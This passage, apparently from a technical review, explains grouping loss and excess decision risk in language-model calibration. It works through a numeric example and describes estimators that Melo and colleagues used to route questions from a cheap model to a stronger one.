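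Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in language models on questions with inherently noisy answers. The loss was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The earlier abstract also reported that it fell with model size but said that instruction tuning increased it, so the finding about size looks more secure. The estimators also identify subgroups for which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

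Melo and colleagues also estimate excess decision risk, the extra expected loss from acting on a model's prediction instead of the true probability. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, this is the excess risk under zero-one loss. For the earlier model that always predicts 0.6, it is 0 in the 0.9 group and 0.4 in the 0.3 group. The size of the grouping loss alone does not determine this risk, because an error in the predicted probability adds to it only if it changes the decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives an exact formula for the excess risk from miscalibration but only upper and lower bounds for the part from grouping loss.

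These estimators measure excess risk itself, or at least the part that the chosen groups reveal. They need only one label per input and no separate noise estimate, because noise averages out of the signed errors. Melo and colleagues used them to decide which questions a cheap language model should pass to a stronger one, and obtained higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. This shows that the estimates rank questions usefully, but they could do so even if the estimated amounts were too low.
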